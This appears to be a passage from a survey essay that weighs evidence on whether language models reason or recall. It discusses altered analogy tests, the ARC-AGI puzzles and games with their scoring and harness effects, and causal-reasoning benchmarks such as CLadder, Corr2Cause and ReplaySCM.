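This shows that GPT-4 could often find the right rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the drop had seemed to cast doubt on. It doesn't show that counting was the whole problem, because some of the improvement may have come from writing more. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, too few to rule out a modest gap between it and people.

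Two of Lewis and Mitchell's results are hard to explain by counting. When they asked the models which letter came next in a new alphabet, the answers were mostly right. They also reused the original study's number puzzles, which are grids of nine cells with one left blank. GPT-4 solved 81% of these when the blank was in the last cell, as in the original study, but only 48% when it was somewhere else. People did slightly better with the blank moved. GPT-4 found the blank nine times out of nine in a simple check, so the drop wasn't due to trouble locating it. A language model is trained to continue a text, and filling the last cell is a continuation, but filling an earlier one means using numbers that come after it.

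In late 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave five newer models problems that used Webb and colleagues' rearranged alphabet (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). The relevant letters were next to each other in that alphabet in half of the problems and two places apart in the other half.

| Model | Adjacent letters (%) | Two places apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 97 |
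| Kimi-K3 | 91 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81 | 76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 63 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 30 |

People scored 51.5% on the harder half in an earlier study, and four of the five models beat that. The difficulty has almost disappeared for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.3's score halved when the letters were further apart, and some models failed almost completely at one kind of problem. For example, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded only 3% of the time when it had to replace a wrong letter in a sequence whose letters were two places apart.

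Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so we can't tell from their scores how large the remaining gap is. They also used only one rearranged alphabet, which Hodel and West had published in 2023 along with the problems. Newer models may have trained on it.

### What a drop can mean

The simplest explanation for a drop in score is memorisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines this narrowly as reproducing a text almost exactly. That typically works only if the question has barely changed. Gemma2-27b can't have been doing only that, since it still got 88% with new names and numbers. Memorisation is a better explanation when a model keeps giving the old answer to a question whose right answer has changed.

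A second check is to reword a question without changing its meaning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that a model that reasons should still answer correctly, while one that recalls the answer may fail.

A model may also have relied on a shortcut that the new version removes. Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, describes a system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant tumours. There was also a possible shortcut in one of the analogy tests, where the solver read a story and chose which of two others had the same causal structure. The correct choice often matched the original story sentence by sentence. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct choices to remove this resemblance, and found that GPT-4 seemed more sensitive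 to the change than people were.

In other cases the altered problem is harder. Wu and colleagues asked models for a particular note of a well-known tune, either in its usual key or in another one. Musicians often recall a tune in its usual key and then convert it, and a model that does the same could make mistakes in the conversion even if it knows the tune perfectly. Researchers can allow for this by matching the difficulty of the two versions (as Zhang and colleagues did), testing the conversion separately, or giving the model a tool that does it.

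Some answers are marked wrong only because the problem is ambiguous. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, the rule could be "replace the last letter with *e*", which would turn *i j k l* into *i j k e*. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell. Counting all of these as failures of reasoning would underrate both GPT-4 and people.

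Habits also interfere with people's reasoning. People find it harder to judge an argument fairly when they disbelieve its conclusion, and Webb and colleagues' human participants did worse when the letters were two places apart. If people's and models' scores drop equally on an altered test, the drop isn't evidence that models lack an ability people have. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but expected them to adapt to the new conventions given enough time. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions and examples, and as much time as they need.

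The most informative experiments therefore test people as well as models, check that the model has understood the new convention, and make the original and changed problems equally hard. Lewis and Mitchell tested people and checked the model's understanding, but their two versions may not have been equally hard for the model, since looking up letters in a new alphabet could be harder for it than for a person who can see the alphabet on the screen.

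Even with all these controls, a model can do well on an altered test without having a general method. It can easily reverse a simple change, such as replacing "dogs" with "headphones" in a logic problem, and recall the usual answer. It may also have been trained on the altered version, which is easy to do for the kiwi problems now that Mirzadeh and colleagues have published their templates.

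## Puzzles and games the model has not seen: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests give every puzzle its own rule, which goes further than changing the details of a familiar type of problem. Someone who has solved a thousand of these puzzles still has to work out the rule of the next one, so practice should help less than it does with school arithmetic.

The ARC-AGI tests have three versions, and the best AI systems have now almost mastered all of them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 with 98.5% on the first, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. These scores could come from a broad ability to learn new things or from training aimed at this kind of puzzle.

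### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. For example, every first grid might contain several blue shapes, and every second grid only the largest of them, now red. The solver would have to find the largest shape in the unpaired grid and produce, cell by cell, a grid containing only that shape in red.

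The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea that an object stays in one piece when it moves, and some basic geometry. This makes comparisons between people and machines fairer, since neither should gain much from having read more. Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private.

ARC Prize recounts the tests' history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test. In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest on ARC-AGI-1, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of handwritten operations. Language models became far larger over the next four years but made little progress on the test. ARC Prize took this as evidence that they could only retrieve patterns from their training data and fill in the gaps between them. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3,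 which reasons at length before answering, did much better. ARC Prize saw this as the arrival of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve problems that learned knowledge doesn't cover.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but more complicated rules. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, up from 30 seconds. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% and the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Models closed this gap too, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

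ARC Prize doubts that fluid intelligence accounts for all of this progress. A developer could ask a model to invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model would have trained on so many of the possible puzzles that few of the private ones would still be new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3, which received the grids as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour, but in its reasoning Gemini still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the code these puzzles use. Gemini's training data almost certainly included such puzzles, though this doesn't show how much they raised its score.

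A system can also do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without being able to do anything else. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small model trained only on ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Much more elaborate contest entries have since scored highly on ARC-AGI-2 too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on that test's private puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

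### Right answers from unintended rules

Several rules can fit the examples in a grid puzzle. If the largest shape is always furthest to the left, "keep the leftmost shape" works as well as the intended rule, "keep the largest shape". If the same is true of the test grid, a solver that uses the unintended rule still gets full marks.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents simple new puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, with many variations on each. A solver that has grasped a concept should solve most of the variations, while one that relies on a coincidence in a particular puzzle should fail many of them. People did much better than the programs of the time, including GPT-4.

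Two years later, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, gave these puzzles to newer models and also asked them to state the rule in words. When the grids came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules expressed the intended concept less often than people's did and often relied on superficial features. When the grids came as images, accuracy dropped sharply, although the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' capacity for abstraction with text and understated it with images. The method is limited because the rule a model states may not be the one it used to fill in the grid.

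### Games without instructions

The third test, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 short video games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes one called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object. The symbol must first be changed several times, so the player has to discover what changes it and how. Players know which actions are available and that they should try to win, but nothing on the screen explains how the game works or what counts as winning.

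Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, press an undo key or click a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

ARC Prize designed the games to require exploring, building a world model, choosing a goal and planning how to reach it. The games come closer to testing causal reasoning than the grid puzzles do, because players can intervene, while someone solving a grid puzzle can only look at finished examples. In ls20, for instance, a player can step on a tile to see whether the symbol changes.

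Like the grids, the games assume only core knowledge, including simple physics (such as gravity and bouncing) and the idea that some objects pursue goals. ARC Prize banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, its developers looked for a single program that solved both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

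Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and another 55 for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones, and ARC Prize deliberately made them different in kind. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers much more material to imitate. The 55 games for commercial models could still leak, because testing sends them to the companies' servers.

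### Scoring by number of actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on how far it gets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

Thinking doesn't count as an action. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that completes only the first three levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, gets (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15 = 10% for the game, even though it completed 60% of the levels.

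The pseudonymous critic momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that this makes the score close to pass-or-fail. Steady improvement in play can therefore look like a sudden leap in the score. For example, a model that completes every level of every game but takes four times as many actions as the baseline scores about 6%. If it halves its actions, it scores 25%, and if it halves them again, it scores 100%.

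At launch, the human baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later switched to the median of those who completed the level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline let one lucky player set the standard. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The April paper and ARC Prize's September report on GPT-6 Astra both use the median.

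This median leaves out everyone who got stuck. When ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", it means that at least two people finished each one. This was a condition for including a game, so the test can't contain any that only machines can solve. In the data for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 players finished one game, bp35.

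A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that ARC Prize's testers averaged 48% on the public games, and momom2's rough estimate is 40% to 80%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says people reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the number of testers who failed to finish.

### Scores in 2026 and the early failures

The best score on the private games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. The last column lists the *harness*, the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and interface during a test.

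| Date (2026) | Model | Score (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 | Provider adapter |

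ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it had changed the prompt in its standard harness to explicitly invite models to pass notes to themselves. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

To find out why the early models did so badly, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models most often understood what a single action did but not how the game worked. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in a corner. By its sixth move, Opus had seen that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined these observations into a plan for copying the pattern.

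The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones from their training. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, and wasted its actions as a result.

Models sometimes completed a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That assumption happened to work there, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus kept acting on it until the end. As when a model solves a grid puzzle with an unintended rule, the misunderstanding became apparent only when the situation changed.

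The two models had different weaknesses. Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but never committed to it, and in one game it considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had difficulty condensing its observations into any theory. But the test made OpenAI's models forget their reasoning after every move, and any player in that situation would probably behave the same way.

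### What the harness changes

OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

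Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3's private games, which are harder than the games on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. The comparison of the two scores in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is therefore invalid.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games in both ways. Its standard harness carried forward only the notes that the model chose to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserved the model's reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks:

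| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Under the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then did more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

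Which score to use for a model depends on the comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to news reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, since only Astra had used the adapter. The right way to measure progress between the two models is to use the standard harness for both, which gives 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6.

The fairer figure for a comparison with people is 99.9%. The human players remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, and the adapter lets a model do the same. The adapter contains no hints about the games and relies on settings any OpenAI customer can use, so the extra 37 points didn't come from human strategies. The standard harness also requires a model to write notes good enough for a reader who remembers nothing else. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should cope with this, and it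 is a useful skill, but a model that lacks it may still be able to learn a game.

Other harnesses do contain human strategies. Researchers at Duke University built one for Claude Opus 4.6 that lets the model use code to search its past moves. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in the game tr87 but left it at 0% in bp35. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses built for known games don't help with unknown ones. The example doesn't support this well, because tr87 was also new to the researchers. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, they built their harness around three other games and had no access to the rest. The zero in bp35 could also be due to the game's difficulty, since 12 of the 14 people who tried it failed to finish.

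Chollet's own rule, as The Decoder reports it, is more useful. He rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

### Astra's actions and notes

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. Models that search by trial and error still need many more actions, but once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

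Action counts measure how much a player has to try out, which is only part of what learning requires. Astra could consider any number of moves in its reasoning without adding to its action count. Its run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. People earned bonuses for finishing games, not for using fewer actions, so they had some reason to try things out instead of stopping to think. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes prior experience into account, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much experience of similar games Astra had.

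Astra represented the games in its notes by listing positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn number, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the player's direction. In another, it listed changes to the lengths of coloured mechanisms in order. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. It translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

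Such notes are better evidence of a world model than a score, because a reader can check whether the rules in them are correct. They don't prove that the model used those rules to choose its moves. Stronger evidence comes from a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. A model that tests its predictions and then plans with them is using a world model in the ordinary sense. The human players had no such tools, so scores from this harness are weak evidence of how Astra compares with people.

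### Models that solve the puzzles but not the games

Some models do well on both grid tests and badly on the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |

Doing well on the games takes more than whatever the grid tests measure. Inkling and Sonnet score nearly the same on the grids but 70 points apart on the games. Grok scores lower than DeepSeek's model on both grid tests but higher on the games.

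One explanation is that DeepSeek's model lacks an ability that the games require. In a grid puzzle, the model gets all the evidence at once and has a clear task. In a game, it has to decide what to try, guess the goal and keep track of what it has learned over many moves. It could be good at finding a rule in examples it is given but poor at gathering evidence for itself.

Targeted training is another possible explanation. Developers have had years to produce huge numbers of grid puzzles, but much less time to produce games. If this is the reason, the grid scores overstate how well DeepSeek's model handles new problems of any kind, and the game scores are more accurate. Sonnet's high score could also reflect more training on games.

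The harness could also explain some of the gap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that scores come from either the standard harness or the provider adapter, but the results don't show which one DeepSeek's model used. If the model used the standard harness, and the adapter would help it as much as the new settings helped GPT-5.6, its score would rise to about 17%, still far below Sonnet's. The effect might be larger, though, since Astra's score rose from 17.5% to 98.0% at low reasoning effort.

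The squared formula makes the score even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's model would score about 5.8% if it completed every level with slightly more than four times the baseline number of actions, or if it played efficiently but rarely got past the first level. The first pattern would suggest slow learning, and the second an inability to handle more complicated games. Testing the model with both harnesses and reporting completed levels separately from actions would greatly narrow the possible explanations. Testers would need a new kind of interactive task to check for targeted training.

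### What a full score proves

ARC Prize released its human data before any model had done well, and wrote at the time: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The April paper described efficient adaptation to new domains as a serious weakness of current models. In September, when Astra had a nearly full score, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it did not show AGI. It pointed out that the games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

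These positions are consistent. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that can't learn simple games doesn't meet this definition, but one that can learn them may still be unable to learn a trade. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. But it trusted the low scores too much. Those scores depended on a model's ability to work without a memory as well as its ability to learn, and the formula gave very little credit for succeeding slowly.

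The high scores may also partly reflect developers training for the format. Three games have been public since July 2025 and 25 since March 2026, so a company could have trained a model on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants to exclude it from its official results, but it can't inspect companies' training data.

The contest results suggest that specialised preparation can produce high scores. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. A Tufa Labs entry won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which clicks and keys had any effect.

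The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as GPT-5.6. Astra did better at long office tasks and made fewer false statements on a test of knowledge, but got worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long texts. If its large gain on the games came from a much greater general ability to learn, it might have improved more on these other tests too. But a model can do many of those tasks with knowledge it already has, so they may be poor tests of how quickly it learns something new.

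## Experiments on causal reasoning

The ARC-AGI-3 games reward players for finding out what their actions do, but also for exploring, remembering and planning, so a score on them can't show how well a model reasons about causes. Other researchers have built tests of causal reasoning itself. These tests are hard to write because a model may answer a question by noticing what usually goes together or recalling what it has read, without working out an effect.

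### Observing and intervening

Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person. The correlation, published in 2012, is strong (0.79), but hardly anyone believes that chocolate wins prizes. A likelier explanation is that rich countries buy more chocolate and also pay for more research. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, turn this into a small model based on coin tosses. The first toss decides whether a country is rich. If it is, a second decides whether it eats a lot of chocolate, and a third whether it wins many prizes. Poor countries do neither. Eight countries, one for each way the three coins can fall, look like this:

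| Number of countries | Rich | Much chocolate | Many prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of eight countries eat a lot of chocolate, and one of those two wins many prizes. Someone who observes that a country eats a lot of chocolate should therefore put its chance of winning many prizes at 1/2. If a charity ships chocolate to all eight countries, two of them still win many prizes, so the chance for a country that receives the chocolate is only 1/4.

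Without the data on wealth, the figures would also fit a model in which chocolate itself raises a country's chance of winning many prizes from 1/6 to 1/2. In that model, the shipments would work. The data on wealth count against it, because among the four rich countries, those that eat a lot of chocolate do no better than those that don't.

A causal test should distinguish a model that answers 1/4 from one that answers 1/2. But chocolate is a poor subject for this, because a language model has probably read that eating chocolate doesn't cause people to win Nobel prizes.

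### The dispute over recited causes

In 2023, researchers disagreed about what high scores on causal tests meant, according to *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026). Some took GPT-4's lead over smaller models as evidence that an ability to reason about causes had emerged. *Caliper* cites work by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues for this view. Others attributed the scores to sophisticated pattern matching.

Zečević and colleagues made the best-known case for the second view. Someone can learn that high places are colder by measuring altitude and temperature, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. Language models learn it by reading. Observations alone generally can't answer questions about interventions, but text also includes conclusions people have drawn from experiments. They conjecture that a language model gives a correct causal answer only when that answer was in its training data and repeating it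 was the best way to reduce its training error. They call such models "causal parrots".

The researchers measured how often models were right instead of testing this directly, because a direct test would have required finding the relevant facts in the training data. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45%, and two other models scored 50% and 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, though an earlier version of the questions was online when OpenAI trained it. It also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg.

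That last result fits badly with the conjecture, because a model couldn't have learned what a Quab causes from an encyclopedia. But it is only weak evidence of causal reasoning. The same step works for "A is taller than B and B is taller than C", so a model could answer these questions correctly with a little logic and no understanding of causes.

The source of a model's knowledge also matters less than the name "parrot" suggests. Most people know that smoking causes cancer because they have read or heard it, and they can still reason with it. Evaluators need to find out whether a model can handle causal relations it hasn't read about.

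CLadder is one of two benchmarks from 2023 that were meant to remove the advantage of background knowledge. Its roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions include the probabilities needed to answer them, and some use made-up words for the variables. In one question, the chance that an alarm rings is 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou report that GPT-4 scored 62% and Meta's first LLaMA model scored 44%, while guessing would score 50%.

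The other benchmark, Corr2Cause, goes further and replaces the variables with letters. Each problem in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the correlations among two to six variables and the conditions under which they disappear. The model has to decide whether a causal claim must follow. In the chocolate example, all three variables correlate, but chocolate and prizes become independent once wealth is known. This rules out chocolate directly causing prizes, but it doesn't prove that wealth causes them, since the same pattern would appear if prizes made countries rich and rich countries then bought chocolate.

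Most of the claims don't follow, so a model that always says "no" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the claims that do follow to which it answers "yes"). The score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. GPT-4 had a precision of 21% and a recall of 48%, for an F1 of 29. Random guessing scored 20, and the best of the 17 models, the much smaller BART, scored 33.

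Jin and colleagues then trained models on the task. The best model reached an F1 of 95, but its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the causal claims and to 68 when they renamed the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet. This is unusually clear evidence of narrow skill, because neither change affects the reasoning. However, the models were small by today's standards, and the result doesn't show that all training on causal problems would have the same effect.

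### Fresh questions and memorised diagrams

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept ordinary language but used texts that the models couldn't have seen. They distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. Level 1 retrieves causal knowledge from memory or from the text at hand, while level 2 works out causal relations that are new to the model. To tell the two apart, they collected news articles from the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January and April 2024, after the four models' training data ended. The resulting benchmark, CausalProbe-2024, includes a harder version with made-up cause-effect pairs among the wrong answers. These are the percentages of correct answers, with two older benchmarks, COPA and e-CARE, for comparison:

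| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe, easier | CausalProbe, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75 | 68 | 62 | 57 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 94 | 78 | 72 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95 | 81 | 73 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99 | 86 | 76 | 69 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models are capable only of level 1 causal reasoning. The drop is compatible with that conclusion but doesn't show that it's true. GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions and answers, so some may be unclear or wrong, and nobody matched their difficulty to that of the old ones. The new questions also come with a passage, so they partly test reading comprehension.

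Chi and colleagues also argue that predicting the next word is a poor way to learn about causes, because the order of words often differs from the order of events. But a model can learn from "the school closed because it rained" that the rain came first, and the researchers accept that varied enough text can teach a model to work out the order of events.

The evidence of recall is better for *causal graphs*, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Language models had seemed to draw standard graphs more accurately from the names of the variables than statistical methods could from data. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) checked whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised these graphs, many of which date from the 1990s. When the prompt gave only a graph's name, the F1 for listing its variables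 was a perfect 1.00 for three of the six graphs. When the prompt listed the variables but no arrows, the F1 for the arrows was 1.00 for the three smallest graphs and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the others.

The first test is better evidence of whether a model has seen the graph, because a model can't deduce from a name like "Alarm" exactly which variables somebody put in a diagram decades ago. It may still draw many arrows correctly without having seen the graph, since it can guess that smoking leads to cancer.

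The researchers repeated the tests on four graphs that experts had published more recently, and most scores were zero. However, on one of these graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, a method that builds the graph by asking a language model a series of questions reached an F1 of 0.54. A model that can guess sensibly should therefore have got at least a few arrows right in the memory test, so its zero may partly reflect how the prompt was worded.

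The same method scored 0.93 on Asia, a graph of similar size from the old collection. Memory probably explains much of this difference, but disagreement about the right answer may too. The Alzheimer's graph includes every arrow at least two of five experts accepted, and the experts disagreed a good deal. Combining the language model's guesses with a statistical algorithm raised the score on that graph to 0.67, so recalled knowledge can still help a scientist who wants a first draft.

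### Removing the familiar words

Yu and Zhou's test, Caliper, compares each question with a copy that replaces the variable names with placeholders. "Smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, while the probabilities stay the same.

On CLadder's questions about interventions, five small models fell from an average of 62% to 54%, and nine larger ones fell from 64% to 58%. The small models dropped 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but their scores rose on some subjects about which people have few causal beliefs. This pattern is consistent with the models relying on what they had read about vaccines and smoking.

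Two of Yu and Zhou's further arguments are weaker. They conclude that the placeholders don't make questions harder in general, because the small models did no worse with them on questions about plain observation. But the models got only 51% of those questions right with the ordinary names, which is near chance, so their scores had little room to fall. Yu and Zhou also point out that the drop disappeared on questions that used made-up words from the start, but there too the models that still gave varied answers were near chance.

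Some of the altered questions are also garbled. The question about coffee and the alarm became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", although the rest of the text still said "drink coffee".

The drops on two other benchmarks were much larger, from 92% to 62% and from 81% to 63% for the larger models, but they are weak evidence about reasoning. The questions supply no probabilities, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X1. A reader told that a person dropped an X1 can't tell whether it broke, because that depends on whether X1 is a glass or a pillow.

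Most of the models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3 points on CLadder. Yu and Zhou tested no commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results mainly show that openly available models rely on familiar words when they can't write out their reasoning.

### Inferring rules from interventions

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires models to produce a complete set of causal rules that a program can run, because a correct "yes" can come from memory or luck. Suppose a system has three variables, each either 0 or 1. A is set from outside, B copies A, and C copies B. If nobody interferes, all three always have the same value, and "C copies A" fits the data as well as "C copies B". An experimenter can find out which rule is right by holding B at 0 while A is 1. C then becomes 0, so it must be copying B.

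A model taking the test gets several tables of results, each from a different intervention, and has to write a rule for every variable that the system computes. The rules can combine variables with operations such as "and", "or" and "not". A program then runs the rules on those tables and on interventions the model hasn't seen. In the example, a model with the right rules would predict that C is 1 when A is 0 and an intervention holds B at 1. Any rules that give the right results count as correct, however the model writes them.

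In the easier version, the model also learns the order in which the variables influence one another, so it knows that B can't depend on C. The harder version hides this order. Batzoglou tested nine language models and two conventional search programs on 250 problems of the harder kind. The table gives the best five models and both programs:

| System | Parent F1 | Exact parent map (%) | All given tables right (%) | All given and new tables right (%) |
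|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.891 | 28 | 63 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.844 | 19 | 42 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.805 | 16 | 18 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.774 | 12 | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.740 | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| Statistical search program | Not given | Not given | 100 | 62 |
| Symbolic search program | Not given | Not given | 90 | 54 |

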